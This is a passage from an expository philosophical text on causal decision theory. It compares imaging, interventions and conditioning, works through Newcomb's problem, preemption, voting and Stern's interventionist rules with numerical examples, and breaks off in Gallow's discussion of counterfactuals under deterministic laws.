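If a model contains probabilities instead of equations, a setting fixes only the chances of the outcomes. This is closer to Lewis's own account, in which a dependency hypothesis is a set of counterfactuals, one for each act, about what the chances would be. Gallow proves that, given some assumptions about how to describe outcomes, this version gives the same answers as Stalnaker's whenever each act would give some outcome a chance of 1.

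### Supposing an act by imaging

James Joyce's version starts with how an agent's other beliefs should change when she supposes that she does A. Joyce requires the new degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability, to give A a probability of 1, and to give every proposition X at least the probability that "A and X" had before. Conditioning on A satisfies all three conditions, and so does imaging, an operation that Lewis described in 1976.

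Imaging on an act A reassigns probability one possible world at a time. A world in which the agent does A keeps its probability. All the probability of any other world moves to the nearest world in which she does A, or is divided among the nearest worlds if several are equally near. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem thinks she is as likely to take one box as two, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. If the nearest world is the one with the same contents in the opaque box, the probabilities change as follows.

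| World | At first | Conditional on taking one box | Imaged on taking one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Imaging moves 0.005 from the third row to the first and 0.495 from the fourth to the second, so the probability that the box is full stays at one half. Joyce's formula is

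U(A) = sum over worlds w of P^A(w) × V(w)

where P^A is the agent's probability distribution imaged on A. Taking one box is worth 500,000, and imaging on the other act gives 501,000 for both boxes.

The result depends on what counts as near. If we measured nearness by whether the predictor was right, the fourth row's probability would move to the first row, and taking one box would look very good. Imaging therefore has the same ambiguity as counterfactuals, and Joyce removes it in the same way, by asking what the act would cause.

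Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, draws two consequences. First, CDT and EDT use the same formula, the average value of an act on the supposition that the agent performs it, and disagree only about how to suppose. Second, with imaging, CDT no longer depends on a correct list of K's. An agent can divide the possibilities however she likes, provided she also calculates the value of each part from the imaged probabilities. Richard Jeffrey's formula for the evidential theory already had this property, which Joyce thinks any theory needs in order to apply to the roughly described choices people actually face.

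### Intervening, imaging and conditioning

A causal model determines which world is nearest, so nobody has to judge it. In *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, Huber considers models without loops, where each setting of the exogenous variables yields one world if nobody intervenes and one world for each possible intervention. An intervention moves each setting's probability from the world without intervention to the world with that intervention, which is imaging. The nearest world in which the agent does A is the one with the same exogenous setting that obeys the altered equations.

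Huber also shows that the result is a conditional probability. Ordinary conditioning on "Susan smokes" uses only the information that the sentence is true. If Susan learns something stronger, that an intervention has made the sentence true, she should condition on the set of worlds that the altered equations allow. This gives the same distribution as intervening, provided that what she learns does not change the probabilities of the exogenous settings. Meek and Glymour's added variable also allowed intervening to be represented as conditioning, and it needed a similar assumption.

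In the later *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber gives a formula in which the agent conditions on the act within each exogenous setting and then averages over the settings:

P(y | do(x)) = sum over u of P(y | x, u) × P(u)

This is the adjustment formula with all the exogenous variables taking the place of the common cause. An agent who knew all their values would not need the graph, but in practice she almost never knows them. The formula also faces the problem of settings that are incompatible with the act. Huber notes that some conditional probabilities may be undefined, and assumes that the precautions used elsewhere will work here.

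The philosophical conclusion is that at least one version of CDT is a kind of EDT in which the agent conditions on her total evidence, including the fact that she brings about the act herself. The mathematics supports this conclusion only for agents who have that evidence. If Susan suspects that the gene is influencing her decision in the usual way, she lacks that evidence, and conditioning on what she actually believes may give the evidential answer again.

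### Acts of the form "A or B"

Some acts leave the details open, such as painting a wall either green or purple. EDT can assign a value to such an act, because one can condition on "A or B" as easily as on A. An intervention can't represent "A or B", because it replaces an equation with a single constant.

Pearl considers diners who have had a terrible meal at the first of a town's three restaurants and think they should have asked the taxi driver for either of the other two. Drivers who choose for themselves take 80% of customers to the first restaurant, 10% to the second and 10% to the third. Conditioning on "second or third" gives a probability of one half that the diners would have ended up at the second if they had asked.

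Suppose there are two kinds of driver. One driver in ten takes everybody to the third restaurant. The others take eight customers in nine to the first and one in nine to the second. These habits produce the same overall figures. But if every driver avoids the first restaurant and otherwise keeps the same preferences, nine in ten customers will go to the second. Imaging gives this answer if we count worlds with the same kind of driver as nearest, and divide the probability of each excluded world among them in proportion to their earlier probabilities.

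Pearl points out that both figures assume something about how drivers behave when they have fewer options, which the original model does not specify. A driver who never had to choose between the second and third restaurants might choose either. Without further information, Pearl concludes only that the quality of the meal lies between what it would be at one restaurant and what it would be at the other. Huber agrees that interventions on disjunctions need more structure than these causal models have, and proposes a richer kind of model that includes it.

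An agent making her own choice can usually solve this problem easily. She can evaluate A and B separately, or specify how she would pick between them, for instance by tossing a coin. This replaces "A or B" with a definite act or a definite probability for each act.

### Where the versions disagree

Lewis regarded the differences between versions of CDT as small matters, while Brad Armendt thought them philosophically significant. These differences do not affect Newcomb's problem or the smoking case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Adam Bales's 2016 comparison of special cases in which the background assumptions fail.

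One such assumption is that there is always a fact about what the chances would be. Joyce's counterexample, which Gallow quotes, concerns the chance that an extra child, whom you never actually have, would have become a dentist. Joyce thinks there is no such chance, because the actual facts do not make any figure reasonable. Lewis's hypotheses then do not specify this chance, but a parent can still have some degree of belief that the child would have become a dentist, and Joyce's formula requires only that. Gallow's proof that the two versions otherwise agree also assumes that the agent has no advance information about how chancy events will turn out.

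A more technical dispute is whether Lewis's formula can handle chance. Listwa (2018), in *The Faulty Signal Problem*, sets out an argument that Wlodek Rabinowicz made in 1982. It assumes that if the agent actually does A, what would happen if she did A is what does happen. Take a dependency hypothesis K and a world v in which she does A and K is true. In v, doing A would certainly lead to v. But K determines what A would lead to, so A must certainly lead to v in every world where K is true. On this argument, the formula cannot handle an act with a chancy result, such as a bet on a coin toss.

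Lewis answered by giving up the assumption about imaging for chancy worlds. Listwa cites Bales for an argument that this answer fails, and adds a case without chance that the answer does not cover. A man has a remote control that sends signals into the past. In world 1 he presses button A, and if he had pressed B, world 2 would have resulted. But in world 2, pressing A would have led to a third world rather than back to world 1. The dependency hypothesis that is true in world 1 is therefore false in every world where he presses B, so Lewis's formula has no value for B. Imaging still gives B a value, because it only needs to move the probability of world 1 to world 2.

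A causal model without loops cannot represent Listwa's case. An intervention does not change the exogenous setting, so setting the button to B and then to A gives the same world as setting it directly to A. The translation into causal models is therefore safe for the decisions those models can represent, but it covers fewer cases than Joyce's version.

### Two recent arguments for the theory

Most arguments for CDT appeal to verdicts about particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two that appeal to general features of the theory. Bacon showed in 2022 that only CDT maximises the expectation of an act's actual value, which he takes to be the basic quantity that should guide action. Nielsen showed in 2024 that only CDT respects the value of information.

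Suppose the actual value of an act is the value of what would result from it. Taking one box then has an actual value of 1,000,000 if the opaque box is full and 0 if it is empty. The agent does not know which, so she averages the two. If she uses her present probabilities, she gets q × 1,000,000, which is the causal answer. But an EDT agent can also care about actual value and average it using the probabilities she would have on learning that she took one box, which gives 990,000. In general, this second average is the conditional expected utility, because in the worlds where she performs the act, what would result from it is what does result. So Bacon's argument depends on the premise that the agent should use her present probabilities, and a defender of EDT has no reason to grant it.

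The argument from information has more independent appeal. It seems irrational to pay to avoid free and relevant information. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Once she knows what is in it, she should take both boxes according to both theories. If the predictor is also 99% reliable for people who look, an EDT agent values looking at 11,000 and taking one box without looking at 990,000, so she would pay up to 979,000 to avoid looking. A CDT agent would take both boxes whether or not she looked, so she is indifferent to looking and would pay nothing to avoid it.

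Defenders of EDT can reply that agents who refuse to look usually leave with a million dollars, and agents who look usually do not. They can also question the principle, because CDT agents too should turn down information when getting it would make matters worse, as when a rival can see them looking and will respond. The principle holds for CDT only where looking has no such effects. An EDT agent declines instead because looking is a bad sign, and the original disagreement was about whether signs of that kind should count.

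## Making a difference and being a cause

CDT compares options by how things would go under each. People often shorten this to "do whatever causes the most good", which is wrong because an act can cause a good outcome that would have come about anyway. Under CDT, such an outcome does not count in the act's favor.

### Differences between options

Susan's interventional expected utilities were −22.5 for smoking and −27.5 for abstaining. Only the difference of 5 matters to her choice, and it stays the same whichever fixed baseline we use. Measured from abstaining, the utilities are 5 and 0. Measured from certain cancer without smoking, worth −100, they are 77.5 and 72.5. So an agent can choose without first settling what counts as "doing nothing". Doing nothing is one of her options, and it is sometimes a terrible one, as when a doctor does nothing while a patient bleeds.

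In Lewis's formula, where K is a dependency hypothesis, the comparison between two acts x and y is

U(x) − U(y) = sum over K of P(K) × [V(x, K) − V(y, K)]

Each bracket compares the two acts under the same K, so an agent can use a different baseline for each K, provided she subtracts it from both acts. In Newcomb's problem, suppose we subtract from each column what taking both boxes would pay there. Taking both boxes then scores 0 in each column and taking one box scores −1,000, so a CDT agent still prefers both boxes by 1,000. An EDT agent weights the columns differently for each act, so this subtraction would make her switch to taking both boxes. She can subtract only a single number from the whole table without changing her preferences.

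Even a CDT agent goes wrong if she measures each option against a different baseline. Suppose a charity can fund project A, B or C, which would do 10, 9 and 0 units of good. If it did not fund A it would fund B, and if it did not fund B it would fund C. Measured against what would otherwise happen, funding A makes a difference of 1 and funding B makes a difference of 9, even though A is the best project.

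### Causes that make no difference

Suppose you are deciding whether to shoot someone, and a second shooter will fire exactly when you do not. Let A be 1 if you shoot, B be 1 if the second shooter does, and D be 1 if the victim dies:

B := 1 − A

D := max(A, B)

An intervention that sets A to 1 makes B equal to 0, and one that sets A to 0 makes B equal to 1. D equals 1 in both cases, so the death does not depend on what you do.

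Yet if you shoot, your shot kills the victim, even if a backup would otherwise have done so. Philosophers call this relation between particular events token causation, or sometimes actual or singular causation. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, Sufficient Reason*, gives the example that an assassin's poisoning the coffee caused the victim to die. Cases with a backup are cases of preemption, and they refute the simple theory that one event causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first.

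The equations can still reflect the fact that your shot caused the death. If you shoot, the second shooter does not, so B is 0. If a second intervention holds B at 0 while A is set to 0, the victim lives. Many accounts of token causation rely on a test like this. It is the wrong test for someone who is still deciding, because the second shooter responds to the decision. In Skyrms's terms, B is one of the factors the agent may influence, and holding it fixed would treat it as one she cannot.

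You may also care about whether you are the killer. Suppose the death is worth −100 to you and killing someone yourself is worth a further −10. Shooting is then worth −110 and not shooting −100, so you should not shoot. The death adds −100 to both options, so they differ only in the killing, which depends on you.

In a different case, the second shooter fires whatever you do, so the first equation becomes B := 1 and the second is unchanged. If you also shoot, the bullets arrive together and either would have been enough to kill, which is called overdetermination. Your shot again makes no difference to the death, but now holding B at its actual value doesn't reveal any dependence either. Philosophers disagree about whether each shot is a cause or only the two together. An agent who follows CDT doesn't need to settle this, because the answer wouldn't change the probability of death under either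 option.

Céspedes, in *Overdetermination in Inuitive Causal Decision Theory*, examines what would happen if the theory did use the everyday notion of causing. The formula would be

EU(A) = sum over outcomes O of P(A causes O) × V(A, O)

Suzy wants a bottle broken and does not care how. Billy is about to throw a stone at it, and if she throws too, both stones will hit at once. EDT and ordinary CDT rank throwing and not throwing equally, since the bottle will break either way. The new formula gives throwing a value near 1 and not throwing a value near 0, because her not throwing would not cause the bottle to break. Throwing therefore ranks higher under the new formula, even though it makes no difference to whether Suzy gets what she wants.

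The advice gets worse if Billy will throw only if Suzy doesn't, and he is the better shot, hitting 90% of the time to her 30%. CDT assigns 0.9 to holding back and 0.3 to throwing, so it recommends that Suzy leave the throw to Billy. If we don't count her holding back as a cause of what Billy's stone does, the causing formula assigns 0 to holding back and 0.3 to throwing, so it recommends that she throw, even though she will probably miss.

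Conversely, an omission may make a difference without being a cause. Whether you water a plant makes a difference to whether it lives, but some philosophers deny that omissions can cause anything. If they are right, the causing formula does not count the plant's death against the person who didn't water it. CDT can count the death either way, because it uses only the plant's chances of living with and without water.

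### Good effects and good outcomes

Christopher Hitchcock discussed this mismatch in a 2013 article on what the "cause" in causal decision theory is. Preemption makes trouble for counterfactual theories of causation but not for decision theories built on counterfactuals. Hitchcock's explanation, which Gallow quotes with approval, is that CDT uses what Lewis called causal dependence and never used token causation. One event causally depends on another if it would have had a different chance of happening had the other not happened.

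Hedden (2023) draws a stronger conclusion in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, holding that the right theory evaluates an act by the outcomes that would be likely if one performed it. Hedden considers this "counterfactual decision theory" distinct from causal decision theory and better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that the guiding idea is to promote options that would have good outcomes, and that the slogan about good effects is not completely accurate.

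In one of Hedden's cases, which involves overdetermination, you want a window broken and someone else's rock is about to break it. If you throw your own rock, it will knock the other one aside and break the window itself, but throwing takes some effort. If the broken window is worth 10 and the effort subtracts 1, throwing is worth 9 and not throwing is worth 10. Hedden accepts that every existing version of CDT correctly favours not throwing, but objects that they thereby depart from the idea that is supposed to motivate them, that we should favour acts likely to cause good results.

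Another case concerns acts that are good in themselves. Before dinner you can take a walk or sit at home. All you care about is having the walk and getting cake rather than jello, and the dessert is already in the kitchen. Walking does not cause itself, so Hedden suggests that CDT will ignore its value. Gallow answers that the theory assigns utilities to combinations of an act and a state, so those utilities already include the value of the walk. If the walk and the cake are worth 2 each and the two desserts are equally likely, walking has an expected utility of 3 and sitting at home has an expected utility of 1.

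Hedden's third kind of case involves determinism. You must take one of two bets on whether the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail that you take bet A.

| | They entail it | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | win $1 | lose $10 |
| Bet B | win $10 | lose $1 |

You are nearly certain that the laws are deterministic, so you expect to win $1 if you take A and lose $1 if you take B. But B has the higher payoff in each column, and nobody has causal control over the initial state or the laws, so Hedden thinks CDT must recommend B. Gallow replies that the $10 prize is impossible to win, because you can't take B when the laws and the initial state entail that you take A. The columns are therefore not dependency hypotheses in Lewis's sense.

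CDT's recommendation depends on how we understand "if I took the other bet". If we let microscopic details of the past vary with the choice, A would win $1 and B would lose $1, so A is better. If we instead hold the whole past fixed and imagine a tiny local breach of the laws, A is worth 11p − 10 and B is worth −1, where p is your probability of taking A, so A is better only if p is above 9/11. It is odd for the advice to depend on your own forecast of your choice, but this comes from how we read the counterfactual, and Hedden's theory gives the same advice as Lewis's on either reading.

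So Gallow sees no need for a new name. We use causal language for token causation, where one event causes another, as when a broken window caused a fight. We also use it for influence, where one matter affects another, as when whether we catch the bus affects when we arrive. Token causation bears on who deserves blame, and influence bears on what is under our control. CDT is causal in the second sense, since it tells agents to attend only to what they can influence. Gallow admits that the founders sometimes wrote carelessly. Lewis once described the theory as if it were about acts that tend to cause good results. But the founders also had reason to avoid the word "counterfactual", since they wanted to leave room for colleagues who analysed causal influence in other terms.

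Gallow seems right that the first two cases don't distinguish between the theories, and Hedden seems right that the name misleads people. The point is easier to see in causal models, because the formula contains only P(y | do(x)), which doesn't show whether x caused y.

### Small chances of making a difference

An act may make a difference in some states and none in others. Suppose you sit on a committee of three that decides by majority. The other two members vote independently, each voting yes with probability one half, and you value the motion passing at 100.

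| The other two votes | Probability | If you vote yes | If you vote no | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 1/4 | passes | passes | 0 |
| One yes, one no | 1/2 | passes | fails | 100 |
| Both no | 1/4 | fails | fails | 0 |

The motion passes with probability 3/4 under do(yes) and 1/4 under do(no). The difference of 1/2 is the probability that your vote decides the result, so voting yes is worth 50 more than voting no. Voting yes is therefore the better choice unless it also does more than 50 worth of harm, say by offending a friend. If all three of you vote yes, your vote is arguably one of the causes of the result, even though it makes no difference to it.

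With more members the chance shrinks. If there are 2m others, each voting yes with independent probability p, you decide the matter when they split evenly, which has probability

C(2m, m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)ᵐ

where C(2m, m) is the number of ways to pick which m of them vote yes.

| Members, including you | p = 0.5 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 101 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.010 |
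| 1,001 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10,001 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁹¹ |

When the odds are even, the chance falls slowly, by about a factor of ten for every hundredfold increase in members. A known lean in one direction makes it fall much faster. The tiny numbers in the last column apply only if you know p exactly. If you think every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance that you decide the matter is one divided by the number of members, or 1 in 10,001 for the largest committee.

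Whether such a chance is worth acting on depends on the stakes. Suppose passing the motion would give each of the 10,001 members $100, and you care about all of them equally. The total benefit would be $1,000,100, so a 1 in 10,001 chance of securing it is worth $100. Someone who treats the chance as zero because their vote "won't make a difference" leaves that $100 out of their decision.

Sometimes an act makes no difference in any state. If you know that both colleagues on the committee of three will vote yes, every bracket in the comparison is zero. CDT then permits either vote, unless one is even slightly more pleasant or inconvenient to cast. CDT also permits either option when an act's benefits in some states and harms in others average to zero, even if some people would gain and others would lose.

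This indifference can be uncomfortable. Suppose two shooters are each certain that the other will fire, and each is offered a small payment for firing. Neither can save the victim by holding back, so CDT recommends that each fire, even if both would much rather the victim lived. The victim would live if both held back, but neither can choose what both do, and CDT evaluates only the options an agent has. It leaves open how much each is to blame for the death.

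### When the best act is to leave things alone

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that an act without influence is often the best one available, and that EDT cannot represent the reasoning that shows this.

Suppose your computer works well most of the time but occasionally freezes. There is no repair shop nearby and you know nothing about repairs. It is best to leave the computer alone, because doing so will not change how it behaves (Claim 1) and anything you try will probably make it worse (Claim 2). You can reason this way without knowing any exact probabilities.

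Vassend's formal model has three variables, which we can picture as a heating system. The weather is cold or warm with equal probability. In either weather, a thermostat has a 90% chance of matching the heater to the weather, which means turning it on when it's cold and off when it's warm. The room is comfortable exactly when the two match. The thermostat and the 90% figure are additions, since Vassend says only that a match is likely. You can force the heater on, force it off, or go to the cinema.

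If you go to the cinema, the model stays as it is and the room is comfortable with probability 0.9. Forcing the heater on removes the arrow from the weather to the heater, so the room is comfortable only if the weather is cold, which has probability 0.5. Forcing it off also gives 0.5. Both claims therefore hold under CDT. Meek and Glymour's approach adds a variable to the model, and going to the cinema corresponds to that variable's value "idle".

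In EDT, Vassend argues, a claim about influence has to become a claim about conditional probability. Claim 1 then says that the probability of comfort given the cinema equals the overall probability of comfort. Claim 2 says that the probability of comfort given either kind of interference is lower than the overall probability. But the overall probability is an average of the three conditional ones:

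P(comfort) = P(comfort | on) × Q(on) + P(comfort | off) × Q(off) + P(comfort | cinema) × Q(cinema)

The weights Q add up to 1. An average can't equal its highest term while the other terms are lower, so the two claims contradict each other. Vassend needs only some set of weights that would make the equation true, as a coherent agent's beliefs require, and does not assume that agents have degrees of belief about their own acts. There is also no common cause here to condition on, so the usual way of bringing EDT into line with CDT does not help.

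The proof also requires at least one kind of interference to have a positive weight, an assumption Vassend does not state. If Q(cinema) is 1, the average is just 0.9 and both claims are true. The contradiction therefore arises only for an agent who gives some probability to interfering, as most people do while they are still making up their minds. Suppose the agent is 80% sure she will go to the cinema. Her overall probability of comfort is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and learning that she has gone to the cinema raises it to 0.9. The probability rises because she has ruled out interfering with the heating, not because going to the cinema improved it.

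Her ranking is also correct. Conditioning gives 0.9 for the cinema and 0.5 for either kind of interference, as does intervening. Both of Vassend's claims compare an act with a baseline, the overall probability, but choosing between acts doesn't require one. Going to the cinema makes a large difference compared with her other options.

Vassend answers several objections of this kind. One is that EDT gives the right verdict if we give up Claim 1 and say that leaving the computer alone raises the probability that it works. Vassend thinks the drawback of this reply is too great. If the computer has malfunctioned about once every three weeks, we would naturally assign a probability of 2/3 to its working next week. An EDT agent cannot simply do so, because her overall probability must also reflect how likely she is to tinker with it.

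Another objection is that EDT can put the agent's act into the model as an extra variable and condition on that. Vassend grants that this gives the right verdict, but replies that it uses two distributions, one for the system by itself and one for the system with the agent acting on it, and that only causal reasoning explains how the two are related. If EDT agents may construct their conditional probabilities by causal reasoning, they can copy CDT in every case, including Susan's, and the two theories no longer differ. A further objection is that EDT is only a theory of which acts are rational. Vassend answers that a complete theory should also capture why those acts are rational, particularly when the agent has no exact probabilities to calculate with.

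An EDT agent does not have to copy CDT in the computer case, though the point about copying is a good one. Her figure of 2/3 comes from weeks in which she left the computer alone, so it is already a probability conditional on leaving it alone. If she also knows that amateurs who open up their computers usually make them worse, she can compare the two conditional probabilities without estimating how likely she is to open hers up.

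## Whether a choice that has causes can be treated as an intervention

The interventional formula evaluates smoking as if something outside the model made Susan smoke. But Susan will decide for herself, and the gene influences such decisions. An intervention is by definition independent of the usual causes of the variable it sets. If her decision is not independent of those causes, she needs some other reason to evaluate it as an intervention.

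### One rule and two views of the act

Meek and Glymour use this point to explain the whole dispute. In their view, EDT and CDT both say to choose the option with the highest conditional expected utility, but differ in what kind of event they take the option to be. Susan should abstain if she conditions on smoking as an event with its ordinary causes, but she should smoke if she conditions on an intervention that makes her smoke. Her choice then depends on a fact about how her decision comes about.

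Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, notes that Meek and Glymour take no stand on how agents should answer that question, but Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, attributes to them the stronger conclusion that we should understand CDT in terms of interventions.

The dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists probably doesn't depend on whether a choice that has causes can be treated as an intervention. Causal decision theorists tell Susan to smoke while accepting that the gene influences people's decisions about smoking, and Lewis's and Skyrms's formulas don't mention interventions. But anyone who wants to reach CDT's advice by conditioning needs to know whether a choice is an intervention.

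### Where the independence would come from

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, objects that often no suitable intervention exists. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent's disposition might fully determine her choice, and the predictor might sometimes err only because the evidence about that disposition is imperfect. The choice then has no exogenous term, so nothing outside the model can set it, and the agent has no intervention to condition on.

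She still has to choose, even though she lacks strong libertarian freedom, the power to make choices that earlier causes leave open. Philosophers disagree about whether people have this power, and even whether the idea is coherent. Almost nobody thinks robots have it, but robots face decisions too, and many people study decision theory because they want to program artificial agents. Schwarz concludes that a decision theory shouldn't presuppose libertarian freedom. The word "intervene" makes the assumption easy to miss, because in ordinary English anyone with a real choice can intervene.

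Schwarz's other objection is that the independence may come from something the agent does not control. Suppose the predictor knows her disposition perfectly and errs only because random electromagnetic fluctuations in her muscles sometimes make her take one box when she was disposed to take two. The fluctuations are independent of her disposition and they set the act, so they count as interventions in the technical sense. But if she conditions on them, she is working out how well things would go if her arm twitched, and the twitches need not even respond to her beliefs and desires.

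(Schwarz has a third objection, about agents who don't know which causal model is correct, which belongs to the next section.)

These objections are to Meek and Glymour's version, in which the intervention is an event that might actually happen. With Pearl's do(x), we can replace an equation in the model even if nothing in the world could override the mechanism it describes. So the interventional average is still defined when causes fix an agent's choice, but she can't justify using it by saying that she is intervening.

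### Choosers who can, cannot or might be able to intervene

Stern accepts Meek and Glymour's framework and asks what agents should believe about their own choices. The worked cases here come from an earlier version in Stern's 2016 dissertation, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*.

Some agents can be certain that they are intervening. Suppose Moriah wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, so the two are correlated. But Moriah knows that her iron levels do not influence her decision to use yellow dye, so she can ignore the correlation with fatigue.

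Other agents can be certain that they are not intervening. Suppose Newcomb's predictor is right in every possible case, not just every actual one. Then nothing outside the model can set the choice, because if something could, the choice might not match the prediction. Stern thinks the agent should condition on her act, which gives $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both. The same holds for a predictor with an irreducible 5% error rate, where each choice has a 95% chance of matching the prediction and no hidden factor explains the misses. One box is then worth $950,000 and both are worth $51,000. The same is true if the predictor errs only when the air pressure fluctuates, since the agent doesn't control the air pressure.

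An agent may also be unsure whether she is intervening. Suppose that ten people in a group of a hundred have temporarily received libertarian free will, and nobody knows who they are. The predictor is right about the other ninety people and five of those ten, or 95% of the time overall. Each person should then be 10% confident that she is intervening.

An obvious rule for such agents is to average the two kinds of expected utility. If C is the agent's confidence that she is intervening,

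U(x) = C × (interventional expected utility of x) + (1 − C) × (conditional expected utility of x)

Stern considers this rule and rejects it, because an agent can fail to intervene in more than one way. Suppose Moriah learns that an obsession with Halloween also causes yellowish skin, and that it gets people ostracised at school. She is still certain that her iron levels are not influencing her decision, but an obsession might be. The costume is worth 5 to her, and fatigue and ostracism would each lower her utility by 30. Each of them is 20 percentage points more likely among people with yellowish skin, and she is 50% confident that she is intervening. Under the rule, using the dye is worth 5 − 0.5 × (0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 30) = −1 compared with not using it. Half of the 6-point penalty is for fatigue, which she knows to be irrelevant.

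Stern's final rule, called generalized interventionist decision theory, avoids this by adding the agent's intention to the model:

U(x) = sum over K of P(K) × V(intending x, K)

Each K is a causal hypothesis, with a graph and a set of objective chances, and V is the value the agent expects if she forms the intention and K is true. In some hypotheses the intention has no causes in the model, so forming it is an intervention. In others the obsession influences it. Moriah gives no weight to hypotheses in which her iron levels influence it, so fatigue doesn't affect the calculation. If the intention is as strong a sign of ostracism as yellowish skin is, using the dye is worth 5 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 30 = 2, and she should use it.

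Newcomb's problem has only one common cause, so there the two rules agree. With a predictor who is right 95% of the time about people who are not intervening, and a probability q that the opaque box is full if the agent is intervening, the values in dollars are:

| Confidence that she is intervening | Opaque box only | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000q | 1,000,000q + 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 500,000q + 475,000 | 500,000q + 26,000 |
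| 0 | 950,000 | 51,000 |

She should take both boxes only if she is more than 899/900 (about 99.9%) confident that she is intervening. Susan's threshold is lower, because conditioning favours abstaining by 22 and intervening favours smoking by 5. She should smoke if she is more than 22/27 (about 81%) confident that she is intervening. Stern admits that this conflicts with a near-consensus among philosophers that she should smoke. He suggests that people tend to think of their own decisions as interventions, as if they were legislators deciding whether to impose a ban.

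In the group of a hundred, the predictor is always right about the ninety. Taking one box is therefore worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000q, and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × (1,000,000q + 1,000). If q is one half, these come to $950,000 and $51,000, the same values an EDT agent would calculate from the overall 95% success rate. That rate already includes the ten exceptions, so the agent's uncertainty about whether she is intervening gives her no reason to depart from EDT here.

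Stern's results also depend on what each dependency hypothesis K includes. The opaque box is already full or empty when the agent chooses, and Schwarz finds it natural to say that its contents are no longer a matter of chance. We can then use two hypotheses, one in which the box is certainly full and one in which it is certainly empty. The agent's intention can't change the probability of a full box within either hypothesis, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000 under each, however confident she is that she is intervening. Schwarz concludes that causal models are useful as dependency hypotheses in the theory of Lewis and Skyrms, and that the theory doesn't need interventions.

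This is a serious difficulty for Stern, because the same formula leads to opposite choices under the two treatments of the box. But Schwarz's own approach has the same gap as Lewis's formula. If the predictor is right in every possible case, nobody takes both boxes when the opaque one is full, so the formula has no value for that combination.

### Whether a determined choice is still a choice

Interventionists can reply that the difficult cases are not genuine decisions. On this view, a choice is genuine and subject to norms of rationality only to the extent that it is causally autonomous. Stern finds the idea in J. L. Mackie and Pearl, and perhaps in Ellery Eells, who wrote in 1984 that deliberation seems to lose its point to the extent that you believe other factors influence your act. Mackie held that if your character determines your choice in Newcomb's problem, there is no point in asking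 what it would be reasonable to do.

Stern answers with an argument from Michael Dummett. Someone who is wavering between one box and two may despair at the thought that the predictor already knows what she will do, but she still has to decide, and the thought doesn't help her do so. Asking what to do would be pointless only if trying made no difference, for example if she would end up with both boxes even when she tried to take one. According to Stern, an agent has a decision to make if she doesn't yet know what she will do and believes that she will do whatever she decides.

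An interventionist might still advise her to assume that she is intervening, arguing that otherwise she has nothing to decide. Stern finds this advice implausible for someone with real doubts, because the probabilities of the outcomes depend on whether she is intervening.

Dummett's argument shows that an agent can deliberate without believing that her choice is uncaused. Dummett also thinks she should deliberate by conditioning on her choice, but his argument doesn't establish this. An agent who compares the two acts assuming the box is full, and then assuming it is empty, may waver just as sincerely, and she will take both boxes.

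### Acting on average effects

Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, agrees that actions are not generally interventions, but argues for using the interventional average anyway. When a parent decides whether to pay for an expensive school, household wealth affects both the choice and the child's exam results, so the choice is not an intervention. The parent should still decide by the school's effect on those results, leaving out the part of the correlation between school and results that is due to wealth.

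Suppose half of all families are wealthy, and 80% of wealthy families and 20% of the others choose expensive schools. The pass rates are:

| | Expensive school | Ordinary school |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy families | 90% | 80% |
| Other families | 60% | 50% |
| All families | 84% | 56% |

The overall gap is 28 percentage points. Adjusting for wealth reduces it to 10 points, which Papineau calls the average effect of the school. The overall figures are better for predicting a child's results when we know the school but not the family's wealth. However, the parent can learn how much the school would contribute only from the average effect.

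Papineau explains why this number matters by supposing that the world is deterministic and the agent doesn't know all the relevant facts. Suppose the result occurs exactly when either the act is done and conditions X hold, or other conditions Y hold, which are sufficient without the act. If the act is independent of X and Y, the difference it makes to the probability of the result is the probability that X holds and Y does not, which is the probability that the act will be decisive. This assumes that the act never prevents the result. In Ted's case, asbestos raised the risk of cancer by 5 percentage points. That was the share of sensitive people in the distribution with no "reverse" people, but not in the other distribution.

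If the world is indeterministic, the act changes only the chance of the result. The average effect then measures the average change in that chance, and Papineau thinks agents can use this average in the same way. Either way, rational action depends on causal facts. An "intervention" is just a technical device for describing the correlation that would remain if other causes of the result were not interfering.

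This answers Schwarz's objections about availability and control, since it doesn't require the agent to be the source of any independence. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, we can compare one-boxers and two-boxers whose opaque boxes have the same contents. Whether those boxes are full or empty, the two-boxers get $1,000 more, even if earlier causes fully determine everyone's choice.

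Like any adjustment, the comparison needs each group to include both people who performed the act and people who didn't. If the laws are deterministic and we group people by their whole past, no group can include both, because each past, together with the laws, allows only one act. To say how the alternative would have turned out, we then have to suppose that the past or the laws were different too.

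### What would have been different under deterministic laws

Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, sets out the problem. Laws are deterministic if two possible worlds that obey them can differ only if their initial conditions differ. Call any violation of the actual laws a miracle. Suppose that the laws are deterministic, that there are no miracles, and that you choose option a rather than b. Four claims then look plausible:

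1. If you had not chosen a, there would not have been a miracle.
2. If you had not chosen a, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
3. If you had not chosen a, at least one thing that is actually true would have been false.
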